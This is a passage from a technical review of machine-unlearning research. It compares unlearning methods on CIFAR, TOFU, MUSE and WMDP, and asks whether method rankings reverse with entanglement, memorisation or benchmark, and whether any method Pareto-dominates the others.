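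$$\text{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_r\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j\in D_f}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_f\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

The entanglement score is high when the forget and retain sets are widely spread and their centres are close together. To vary the score, Zhao and colleagues ranked the training images by distance from the overall centre and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. The forget set with the most distant images was the least entangled.

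They also built forget sets with low, medium and high memorisation, using the measure that Triantafillou and colleagues later adopted: how much the chance of a right answer drops when an example is left out of training. They score each unlearned model by how closely its accuracy $a$ matches that of the retrained reference on the forget, retain and test sets:

$$\text{ToW}=\prod_{D\in\{D_f,\,D_r,\,D_{\text{test}}\}}\big(1-|a(f_{\text{unlearn}},D)-a(f_{\text{retrain}},D)|\big)$$

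ToW stands for "tug of war", and a score of 1 means a perfect match. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. Fine-tuning here means further training on the retain set alone, and L1-sparse adds a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. NegGrad is gradient ascent, and NegGrad+ adds a retain loss. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would differ without the forget set. SalUn and Random-label train the network to give forget-set images wrong labels.

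| Method | Low entanglement | High entanglement | Low memorisation | High memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.988 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.760 |
| L1-sparse | 0.945 | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.629 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.800 | 0.965 | 0.661 |
| NegGrad | 0.929 | 0.766 | 0.938 | 0.325 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.928 | 0.744 | 0.986 | 0.381 |
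| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.618 | 0.774 | 0.886 |
| Random-label | 0.767 | 0.443 | 0.709 | 0.877 |

Every method does worse at high entanglement, and the gap between the best and worst grows from 0.19 to 0.47. But the order of the seven methods doesn't change, so Kendall's tau is 1. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, tau for the same methods is 0.90. An eighth method, SCRUB, trains the network to diverge from the original network's outputs on the forget set and match them on the retain set. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB is third at low entanglement, less than 0.01 behind the leader, and first at high entanglement.

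Memorisation does change the ranking of the methods, with a tau of −0.52. SalUn trails NegGrad+ by 0.19 on the least memorised images and leads it by 0.23 on the most memorised, and the 95% intervals from repeated runs do not overlap in either comparison. SalUn sharply lowers accuracy on the forget set. A retrained network still classifies unmemorised images correctly, so SalUn lowers accuracy too far on those images. The retrained network gets many memorised images wrong, so SalUn comes close to matching it on them. The reversal therefore depends on scoring against a retrained reference. On CIFAR-100, however, NegGrad+ wins at all three levels of memorisation.

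Zhao and colleagues suggest that relabelling methods do worse under high entanglement because a wrong label for one image spreads to its neighbours in the retain set. Their CIFAR-10 results do not fit this explanation well, because at high entanglement SalUn still classifies 99.97% of the retain set correctly. Its low score comes from the forget set, where its accuracy is 41%, compared with 77% for the retrained network.

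In this experiment, average memorisation in the CIFAR-10 forget sets also rises with entanglement, from 0.08 at low entanglement to 0.39 at high, while the score for leaving the model unchanged falls from 0.944 to 0.759. The methods have more to remove from the most entangled set, which could account for some of the drop in scores.

### Choosing a method for each part of the forget set

If the best method depends on the examples, a developer could divide the forget set and treat each part differently. Zhao and colleagues' scheme, RUM (refined-unlearning meta-algorithm), splits the forget set into groups of examples that the model has memorised to a similar degree, then unlearns the groups one after another, with a method chosen for each. Groups not yet unlearned count as retain data.

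On CIFAR-10, a combined approach that left the least memorised images alone, used fine-tuning for the middle group and used SalUn for the most memorised scored 0.965. Fine-tuning, the best single method when applied to all three groups at once, scored 0.849. However, fine-tuning applied group by group scored 0.937 ± 0.052, so most of the gain came from the split, and the extra benefit of switching methods is within the noise. The grouping has to be meaningful, since random groups of the same size lowered fine-tuning's score to 0.712. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was best for every group, so there was no reason to switch methods.

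Zhao and colleagues' method, RUM, splits the data to be forgotten by memorisation. They leave splitting by entanglement and applying the method to language models to later work. Memorisation scores take a lot of computation because they require training many networks. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) tries substitutes that need less computation, but it applies the same algorithm to every group and so does not test the choice of method. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) lists the computation required among RUM's drawbacks, along with its failure to account for how a model represents each example internally.

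### Entanglement in language models

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) provide the cleanest evidence on language models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia text. They varied the share of training steps, from none to all, in which biology articles could update only a small reserved part of the network and a tenth of the other articles trained the network with that part switched off. The larger this share, the further apart the model's representations of biology and other subjects became, on Zhao and colleagues' score and two other measures.

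They then removed biology from all six models with the same data and three methods: WGA, RMU and weight divergence regularisation (WDR), which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. At the same amount of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on the retain set as the least entangled models under WGA and RMU, and 1.3 times as much under WDR, where the error bands overlap. The paper acknowledges that the training procedure may have changed other properties of the models, but the design rules out differences in data and algorithm as explanations.

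Entanglement increases the damage unlearning does to retained knowledge, and more so for some methods than for others, but this does not amount to a ranking reversal. Wybitul and colleagues did not set out to compare methods, but they report that RMU's retain losses are about a hundred times smaller than WDR's. A fourfold change in RMU's losses is far too small to reverse the ranking of the two methods.

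*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* found that unlearning part of a passage works better when the training text keeps the facts to be forgotten separate from the facts to be kept, instead of mixing them in one narrative. TOFU avoids this problem because its forget sets consist of whole authors.

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that entanglement correlates with accuracy in opposite directions after two different unlearning methods. They measured entanglement using two networks, one of characters in the Harry Potter novels and one of US senators and related names, with links between names that appear together. A question scores higher if it mentions more names close to the centre of the network. Before unlearning, models answer high-scoring questions more accurately, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 between score and accuracy. The correlation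 is still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, after a version of Who's Harry Potter that trains the model on generic continuations. After gradient ascent with a KL retain term, it is negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, at −0.14 to −0.25.

Gradient ascent therefore does most damage to the best-connected facts, while Who's Harry Potter tends to leave them in place. The ranking of the two methods could depend on how well connected the facts in the forget set are, but the correlations are weak, and none after unlearning accounts for more than about 11% of the variation. They also describe how facts within the forget set connect to each other, not how they overlap with the retain set.

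### Questions that mix forgotten and retained content

Hu and colleagues built BLUR to test overlap within a single prompt. In its main test, they join a question about the forget set to one about something the model should still know, and check the answer to the second. For the Harry Potter novels, for example, they ask what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and then about a kingdom in another fantasy series. They do this for TOFU, Harry Potter, WMDP rewritten as open questions, and RWKU, a benchmark in which a model must forget 200 famous people it learned about in pretraining.

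The score is the share of the original model's answer to the retain question that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. Each cell below gives the score for the retain question alone, then the score when that question follows a forget question.

| Method | TOFU | Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.323 → 0.308 | 0.311 → 0.142 | 0.234 → 0.056 | 0.249 → 0.092 |
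| Gradient ascent, KL | 0.586 → 0.384 | 0.303 → 0.147 | 0.287 → 0.080 | 0.258 → 0.094 |
| NPO | 0.523 → 0.299 | 0.302 → 0.151 | 0.188 → 0.057 | 0.191 → 0.053 |
| NPO, KL | 0.572 → 0.359 | 0.296 → 0.140 | 0.196 → 0.032 | 0.212 → 0.058 |
| SCRUB | 0.484 → 0.277 | 0.256 → 0.104 | 0.334 → 0.104 | 0.333 → 0.109 |

All the scores fall, but only 7 of the 40 pairs change order. On TOFU, gradient ascent overtakes NPO and SCRUB. On Harry Potter, the order of gradient ascent, its KL version and NPO is reversed. On WMDP, plain NPO overtakes both gradient ascent and its own KL version. No pair changes order on RWKU. Most of the gaps between the pairs that swap are below 0.01. Only gradient ascent and SCRUB on TOFU have a sizeable gap both before and after the swap. Gradient ascent goes from 0.16 behind to 0.03 ahead because its score was already low and had little room to fall.

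The size of the fall is hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues do not score the original model on the combined questions. The original model would not get full marks, since in their printed example it explains Euler's theorem in quite different words when another question comes first.

SCRUB's rank also changes between tasks. It keeps the least on Harry Potter and the most on WMDP and RWKU, but it also forgot the most on Harry Potter and the least on the other two. On each of these three benchmarks, ranking all five methods by how much they keep on separate questions gives the same order as ranking them by how little they forgot, so the table mostly reflects how strongly each run unlearned.

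Thaker and colleagues, who include several of BLUR's developers, had earlier paired TOFU questions in the same way but tested different methods. In their worked example, the retrained reference model invents an answer about the forgotten author and answers the retain question correctly. Gradient ascent scored about the same on paired questions as on single ones. Preference training towards refusals did well on single retain questions but much worse on pairs, because the model often declined to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and then corrupts the prompt, also scored much lower on pairs. Both methods beat gradient ascent on single retain questions, so their advantage depends partly on testing the two kinds of question separately.

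A harmless mention of the forgotten subject can lower an unlearned model's accuracy. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's biology papers, and left the right answer in place. Overall accuracy fell by 12% for the original Zephyr-7B and by 27% for the model after RMU. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with a longer list of terms. RMU started with the highest MMLU accuracy, 61.0%, but dropped to 49.7%, while gradient ascent, both versions of NPO and SCRUB stayed between 56% and 61%.

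The ranking clearly changes here, and RMU's design helps explain why. RMU scrambles the hidden state when the model processes forget-set text, so a scrambled option could disrupt how the model processes the whole question. Hu and colleagues suggest that the other methods hold up because they make the forgotten terms improbable, which only makes the model less likely to choose a wrong option. However, a stray word in the prompt is enough to hurt RMU, and an algebra question with a virus among its options has no real overlap with virology.

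### Harmless questions close to the target

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) directly tests knowledge adjacent to what is removed. GPT-5.2 identified 25 topics in each of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity sections and wrote four safe, expert-level questions on each topic. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. The table gives MMLU accuracy, then accuracy on these near-target questions. It includes ELM, which trains the model to write about the subject as a novice would, and OrthoGrad, which removes the part of the forget gradient that conflicts with retain data.

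| Method | Biology, Llama-3-8B | Biology, Zephyr-7B | Cyber, Llama-3-8B | Cyber, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 60 / 100 | 59 / 98 | 60 / 97 | 59 / 96 |
| RMU | 40 / 26 | 58 / 47 | 23 / 25 | 58 / 46 |
| ELM | 54 / 48 | 53 / 28 | 54 / 38 | 53 / 35 |
| NPO | 49 / 36 | 42 / 26 | 49 / 77 | 42 / 56 |
| SimNPO | 37 / 29 | 47 / 67 | 37 / 35 | 47 / 62 |
| OrthoGrad | 54 / 38 | 53 / 36 | 41 / 57 | 44 / 30 |

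Most of the damage from unlearning does not show up in MMLU scores. After RMU, Zephyr's accuracy falls by one point on MMLU as a whole and three points on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, but by 51 points on the near-target questions. The choice of retain questions also changes how the methods rank. In Zephyr's biology run, RMU scores 10 points higher than SimNPO on MMLU but 20 points lower on the near-target questions. Tau between MMLU and near-target accuracy ranges from 0 to 0.80 across the four columns.

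These orders are unstable, however. Between Llama and Zephyr, tau for near-target accuracy is −0.40 in biology and −0.20 in cybersecurity. Some of that probably comes from tuning, because the RMU, NPO and SimNPO models on Zephyr are their developers' releases, while Diamant and colleagues chose the settings on Llama. With 100 questions per subject, two methods must differ by about 14 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The methods also differ in how much they removed. On Zephyr, SimNPO kept the most near-target biology but also removed the least of the hazardous biology.

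The questions may also be easier than intended. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B correctly answers all 100 biology questions but only 75% of MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, so some answers may be guessable from the wording.

### Whether overlap predicts the winner

Measured overlap between the forget and retain sets reliably predicts that unlearning will be harder, but the evidence that it predicts which method performs best is much weaker. Entanglement barely changed the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10. On LUME, Ramakrishna and colleagues found that tasks differed in difficulty but did not report any change in the ranking. The most suggestive case is SimNPO, which ranked last on MUSE-News but first on MUSE-Books, where the forget and retain sets lie much further apart inside the model. The experiment that pushed the News sets apart cannot show whether separation explains the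 change in rank, because it also made SimNPO forget more strongly.

The reversal between RMU and NPO offers a more specific test. If RMU beats NPO on weapons knowledge because it handles overlap better, it should keep more of the harmless knowledge close to the target. In Diamant and colleagues' results, RMU clearly does so in only one of four comparisons, biology on Zephyr, where it scores 47% to NPO's 26%. NPO leads by 10 points in two others, which is within the noise, and by 52 points in the fourth, but there RMU had reduced the model to guessing even on MMLU. RMU's advantage on Zephyr biology is also not specific to adjacent knowledge, because the same NPO model trails RMU by 15 points on MMLU as a whole.

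## Whether any method dominates the others

If one method did at least as well as its rivals on every task and every measure, a developer could use it everywhere and ignore ranking reversals. *Pareto dominance* makes this condition exact. Let $m_{t,j}(A)$ be method $A$'s score on measure $j$ of task $t$, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. $A$ dominates $B$ on task $t$ if

$$m_{t,j}(A)\ge m_{t,j}(B)\ \text{for every } j\qquad\text{and}\qquad m_{t,j}(A)>m_{t,j}(B)\ \text{for at least one } j$$

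To dominate $B$ across several tasks, $A$ must do at least as well as $B$ on every measure of every task and better on at least one measure. When scores are noisy, a shortfall within the noise counts as a tie, and $A$ must lead by more than the noise on at least one measure.

If one method dominates another across tasks, their ranking cannot reverse on any of these measures. But a consistent ranking does not establish dominance, because one method might remove more of the targeted content and preserve less of the rest on every task.

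A method that ranks first on an averaged score may not dominate any other method. A harmonic mean of positive scores rises whenever one of them rises, so any method that dominated the winner would have a higher average. First place therefore shows only that no other method in the table dominates the winner. Dominance also becomes rarer as measures are added. If $k$ measures were unrelated, the chance that one of two methods won on all of them would be $2^{1-k}$, which is 25% for three measures and 0.4% for nine.

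### Dominance on TOFU

Dorna and colleagues rank SimNPO first of eight methods on TOFU by the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. The last column below shows how far each method's forgetting score is from the retrained reference's score of 0.31.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Dominated by | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | none | 0.01 |
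| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | none | 0.16 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | none | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | none | 0.21 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | none | 0.66 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | AltPO | 0.25 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | SimNPO | 0.04 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | SimNPO | 0.23 |

Five of the eight methods are undominated. SimNPO dominates only UNDIAL and IdkNLL, because the other five methods all forget more than it does. AltPO's dominance over IdkDPO depends on two ties in figures rounded to two decimals. AltPO would also dominate NPO if NPO's utility were not 0.04 higher, a difference that could be noise. RMU is undominated only because of its privacy score. NPO, AltPO, IdkDPO and gradient difference all dominate it on forgetting and utility alone.

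In the "Dominated by" column, more forgetting always counts as better. By that standard, even the retrained reference, with scores of 0.31, 1.00 and 0.99, dominates only UNDIAL and IdkNLL. If closeness to the reference replaces the forgetting score, SimNPO has the best figure in all three columns and dominates all seven rivals. In Cai and colleagues' rerun of the same benchmark, however, RMU had a higher privacy score than SimNPO, so SimNPO would no longer dominate RMU.

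Each of the three scores is also an average, so a method could dominate another on all three and still do worse on some of the 18 underlying numbers.

### The bootstrapping methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, claim consistent gains over existing methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. They aim to fix a weakness of gradient ascent and NPO. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, lowering one answer's probability raises others, and they found that the increase goes to answers to which the model already gave a high probability, often paraphrases of the original. In one example, NPO cut the probability of a TOFU answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied that the author mainly writes in English, the fact it was supposed to forget.

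Their first method, BS-T, lowers the probability of the likely alternatives along with the original token. At position $i$ of a forget text it minimises

$$\sum_v t_i(v)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<i}),\qquad t_i=(1-\lambda)\,e_{y_i}+\lambda\,q_i$$

where $v$ runs over all tokens, $e_{y_i}$ puts all its weight on the true token, and $q_i$ is the model's own prediction, restricted to its $k$ likeliest tokens and held fixed during the update. UNDIAL does the opposite and passes probability on to the tokens that the model ranked next. If the $k$ tokens held all the probability, the gradient of the added term would be zero, and BS-T would reduce to gradient ascent at $1-\lambda$ times its usual strength. Any further benefit has to come from positions where the model spreads probability more widely.

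BS-S extends the idea to whole answers. It samples up to five confident answers from the model for each forget prompt and adds them to the forget set.

The table gives results for all three benchmarks. TOFU cells show forgetting and utility after removing 10% of the authors from Llama-3.1-8B. WMDP cells show biology accuracy, cybersecurity accuracy and MMLU on Zephyr-7B. MUSE cells show verbatim memory, knowledge memory and retained knowledge on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

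| Method | TOFU | WMDP | MUSE-News | MUSE-Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.01 / 0.73 | 64 / 45 / 58 | 57.9 / 64.4 / 55.5 | 99.7 / 47.1 / 69.1 |
| Retrained reference | 0.57 / 0.75 | none | 20.2 / 31.7 / 56.0 | 14.5 / 30.3 / 68.7 |
| BS-S | 0.58 / 0.71 | 26 / 27 / 54 | 27.1 / 32.5 / 47.7 | 0 / 0 / 38.5 |
| BS-T | 0.57 / 0.70 | 26 / 28 / 52 | 28.4 / 32.8 / 46.0 | 0 / 0 / 38.4 |
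| RMU | 0.55 / 0.72 | 29 / 27 / 55 | 38.6 / 50.9 / 49.6 | 3.9 / 0.6 / 0.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.18 / 0.72 | 27 / 31 / 44 | 46.1 / 60.4 / 50.1 | 22.0 / 30.1 / 60.1 |
| WGA | 0.41 / 0.70 | 27 / 30 / 48 | 37.1 / 57.3 / 47.8 | 0 / 0 / 25.2 |
| NPO | 0.57 / 0.70 | 27 / 30 / 44 | 29.1 / 32.9 / 46.5 | not reported |
| Gradient difference | 0.45 / 0.55 | 27 / 28 / 43 | 32.5 / 34.8 / 46.0 | 0 / 0 / 0.4 |

BS-S leads or ties on forgetting in every column, but on retention RMU beats it by one point on MMLU and SimNPO beats it by 22 points on Books. Li, Wang and colleagues test nine TOFU settings, combining three base models with three sizes of forget set. BS-S has the highest or joint highest forgetting score in all nine, but never the highest utility. It comes closest to dominating gradient difference, which beats it only on utility, and only when removing 1% of the authors from the smallest model. NPO beats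 BS-S on utility by 0.02 and 0.03 in two of the 1% settings, and the Books table omits NPO.

BS-S matches or beats BS-T on all of these measures, the only clear case of dominance across all three benchmarks in the paper. However, many of the gaps are tiny, and the tables give no spread across seeds. BS-S also takes longer to train because it has to sample answers, so it doesn't dominate BS-T if training time counts as a measure.

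None of these scores includes privacy. On Books, BS-S removes all the verbatim and knowledge memory that the tests detect, while the retrained reference still scores 14.5 for verbatim memory and 30.3 for knowledge memory. SimNPO is closer to the reference than BS-S on all three Books measures, but BS-S is closer on both News measures of forgetting. If the goal is to match the reference's level of forgetting, the ranking of the two methods therefore reverses between Books and News.

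TOFU results conflict on how close SimNPO comes to the retrained reference. For Llama-3.2-1B with 10% of the authors removed, Dorna and colleagues report a forgetting score of 0.31 for the reference, but Li, Wang and colleagues report 0.58. SimNPO's score of 0.35 is far from 0.58, while NPO's score matches it. Dorna and colleagues rescale their measures against the model before unlearning, which may explain some of the difference. Until somebody reconciles the two reference scores, SimNPO dominates on closeness to the reference only under Dorna and colleagues' version of the score.

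Li, Wang and colleagues also use a language model as a judge and report that their methods score higher on "similarity", which they interpret as better forgetting. But under the instructions they print, an answer identical in meaning to the forgotten one gets 5 and a completely different one gets 0. If the judge followed these instructions, a higher score means worse forgetting.

The competing methods received some tuning, by grid search on the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. The number of hyperparameter combinations varied, with 25 for each bootstrapping method, 21 for RMU, 20 for SimNPO, 18 for WGA, 12 for NPO and 7 for gradient difference. On TOFU, all methods used the same learning rate, and the choice of rate can affect their ranking.

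### UnlearningSoup

Yang and colleagues test BS-T on the same three benchmarks, but their paper shares two authors with the bootstrapping paper, so it is not an independent repeat. Their results still show how much the order depends on the run. On MUSE-News, they combine verbatim and knowledge memory into one number (lower is better), and BS-T scores 24.8 and WGA 2.8. Applying the same formula to the earlier paper's figures gives 30.7 for BS-T and 48.3 for WGA. The order on retained knowledge also changes, from 46.0 for BS-T and 47.8 for WGA to 43.9 and 30.3. The models start from nearly the same scores in both papers, so a difference in settings is the most likely cause.

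UnlearningSoup works on top of any of these methods, so the first comparison is between each method with it and the same method with ordinary tuning. Its faster version, EfficientSoup, blends the original model with two unlearned ones. The main tables allow 126 such comparisons for EfficientSoup, because seven methods each have two scores on each of six TOFU models, WMDP, MUSE-News and MUSE-Books. EfficientSoup improves the score in 120, ties in 4 and lowers it in 2, both times by less than 1%. It also cuts computing time by 60 to 70%.

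EfficientSoup comes close to dominance across all three benchmarks, but only over the same method without blending, and the measures again leave out privacy. Yang and colleagues also report that blending can either strengthen or weaken a model's resistance to relearning, in which an attacker trains the model on the forgotten material again. EfficientSoup therefore does not dominate ordinary tuning when resistance to relearning is included.

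The second version, PerformanceSoup, blends the models that tuning has already produced. It adds them one at a time from best to worst, weights each by its score, and drops any that makes the blend worse. It doesn't reduce the number of tuning runs, and its gains on WMDP and MUSE are mostly smaller than EfficientSoup's.

BS-T with EfficientSoup comes closest to dominating the others. When the other six methods also use EfficientSoup, it matches or beats four of them (gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and SatImp) in all 18 columns. It doesn't dominate WGA, which forgets far more of the news articles (2.6 against 21.3), or LUNAR, which produces better text on all three Qwen models according to a language-model judge.

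Several things weaken that claim. The comparison omits RMU, which preserved more MMLU performance than either bootstrapping method in the earlier paper. SimNPO's result on Books also depends on how strongly it unlearned. Its retained-knowledge score was 60.1 in the earlier paper but 42.0 after tuning here, where it also removed more of the novels. Yang and colleagues tuned the rivals, but carrying settings over from TOFU may have put some of them at a disadvantage on the other benchmarks.

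The main TOFU score also merges forgetting and retention in a way that rewards imbalance. With $E$ for the quality of erasing and $R$ for the quality of retention, each out of 10, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{E^2+R^2}{2}}$$

A model that erased everything and retained nothing would score 7.1, higher than tuned NPO (5.7), WGA (6.8) and SimNPO (6.9) on Llama-3.2-1B. It would also outscore a model with 7 for both forgetting and retention, which would get 7.0. A harmonic mean would give the model that retained nothing a zero. BS-T ranks first on this score for all six models, but that doesn't show that it beats each rival on both forgetting and retention.

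### Methods that leave the weights alone

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged, which avoids the trade-off that comes from editing them. One is embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO), proposed by Liu and colleagues in 2024. When its classifier flags a prompt, ECO corrupts the prompt's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens) so that the model cannot answer properly. It leaves all other prompts unchanged.

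The argument that such a method would avoid reversals is simple. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a share $b$ of harmless questions. If the original model scores $U_0$ on them and $U_c$ when their prompts are corrupted, the utility after unlearning is

$$(1-b)\,U_0+b\,U_c$$

If the classifier is perfect, $b$ is zero and the model keeps all its utility on every task, regardless of the base model or how much the forgotten and retained knowledge overlap in the weights. Forgetting likewise depends on the share of forget-set questions that the classifier catches. A method that caught them all and flagged nothing else could match or beat every weight-changing method on the usual scores.

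The accuracy of a filter's classifier varies by task. A classifier can recognize TOFU's forget questions by the names in them, but hazardous biology and MUSE-News have no such marker. The ranking of filters could therefore also change between tasks, because of the classifier rather than the weights. Filters also have difficulty with prompts that mix forget and retain questions, as ECO did in Thaker and colleagues' tests.

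The usual objection to filters is that the knowledge stays in the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter, and the record of a person who asked for deletion would still be stored. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that changing the weights is harder to circumvent than detectors or instructions in the prompt, particularly for models with public weights. Dorna and colleagues add that methods like filtering do not scale well as removal requests accumulate.

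How much protection a filter gives depends on the task. If a company runs the model on its own servers and wants to stop users from getting help with a weapon, a filter that works may be enough. But it leaves the model as exposed as before to an attacker who has the weights. On that measure, a filter ranks below any method that removes even part of the knowledge, so it cannot dominate such a method. Changing the weights does not guarantee removal, though, since brief retraining can bring back much of what RMU suppressed. A weight-changing method also cannot dominate a perfect filter if it reduces the model's utility at all.

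### Tasks held back from the designers

The bootstrapping and UnlearningSoup results come from benchmarks that the researchers could consult while developing and tuning their methods. A stricter test would develop a method on some tasks and score it on others. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, a program with this separation built in, which generates research problems for AI agents that write and run code on their own. An agent develops part of a learning algorithm, such as its loss function, on one group of datasets. DiscoGen then scores the algorithm on a second group, kept hidden until the agent has finished.

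With $d$ datasets, each of which can go to development, to the final test or to neither, there are

$$3^d-2^{d+1}+1$$

ways to have at least one of each. TOFU, MUSE and WMDP would give 12. Goldie and colleagues report that the algorithms agents discover often do worse on the hidden datasets than on the ones used for development. That is a general result about machine learning algorithms, not direct evidence about unlearning losses, but it is a reason to doubt that a lead on familiar benchmarks will carry over to a new one.

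BS-T and BS-S would be good candidates for such a test. Li, Wang and colleagues say that the weight $\lambda$ typically needs tuning for each dataset and model. On TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, BS-T does best at $\lambda=0.2$, and its combined score drops significantly on either side. The two methods' results on three benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how either would do on a fourth with its settings already fixed.
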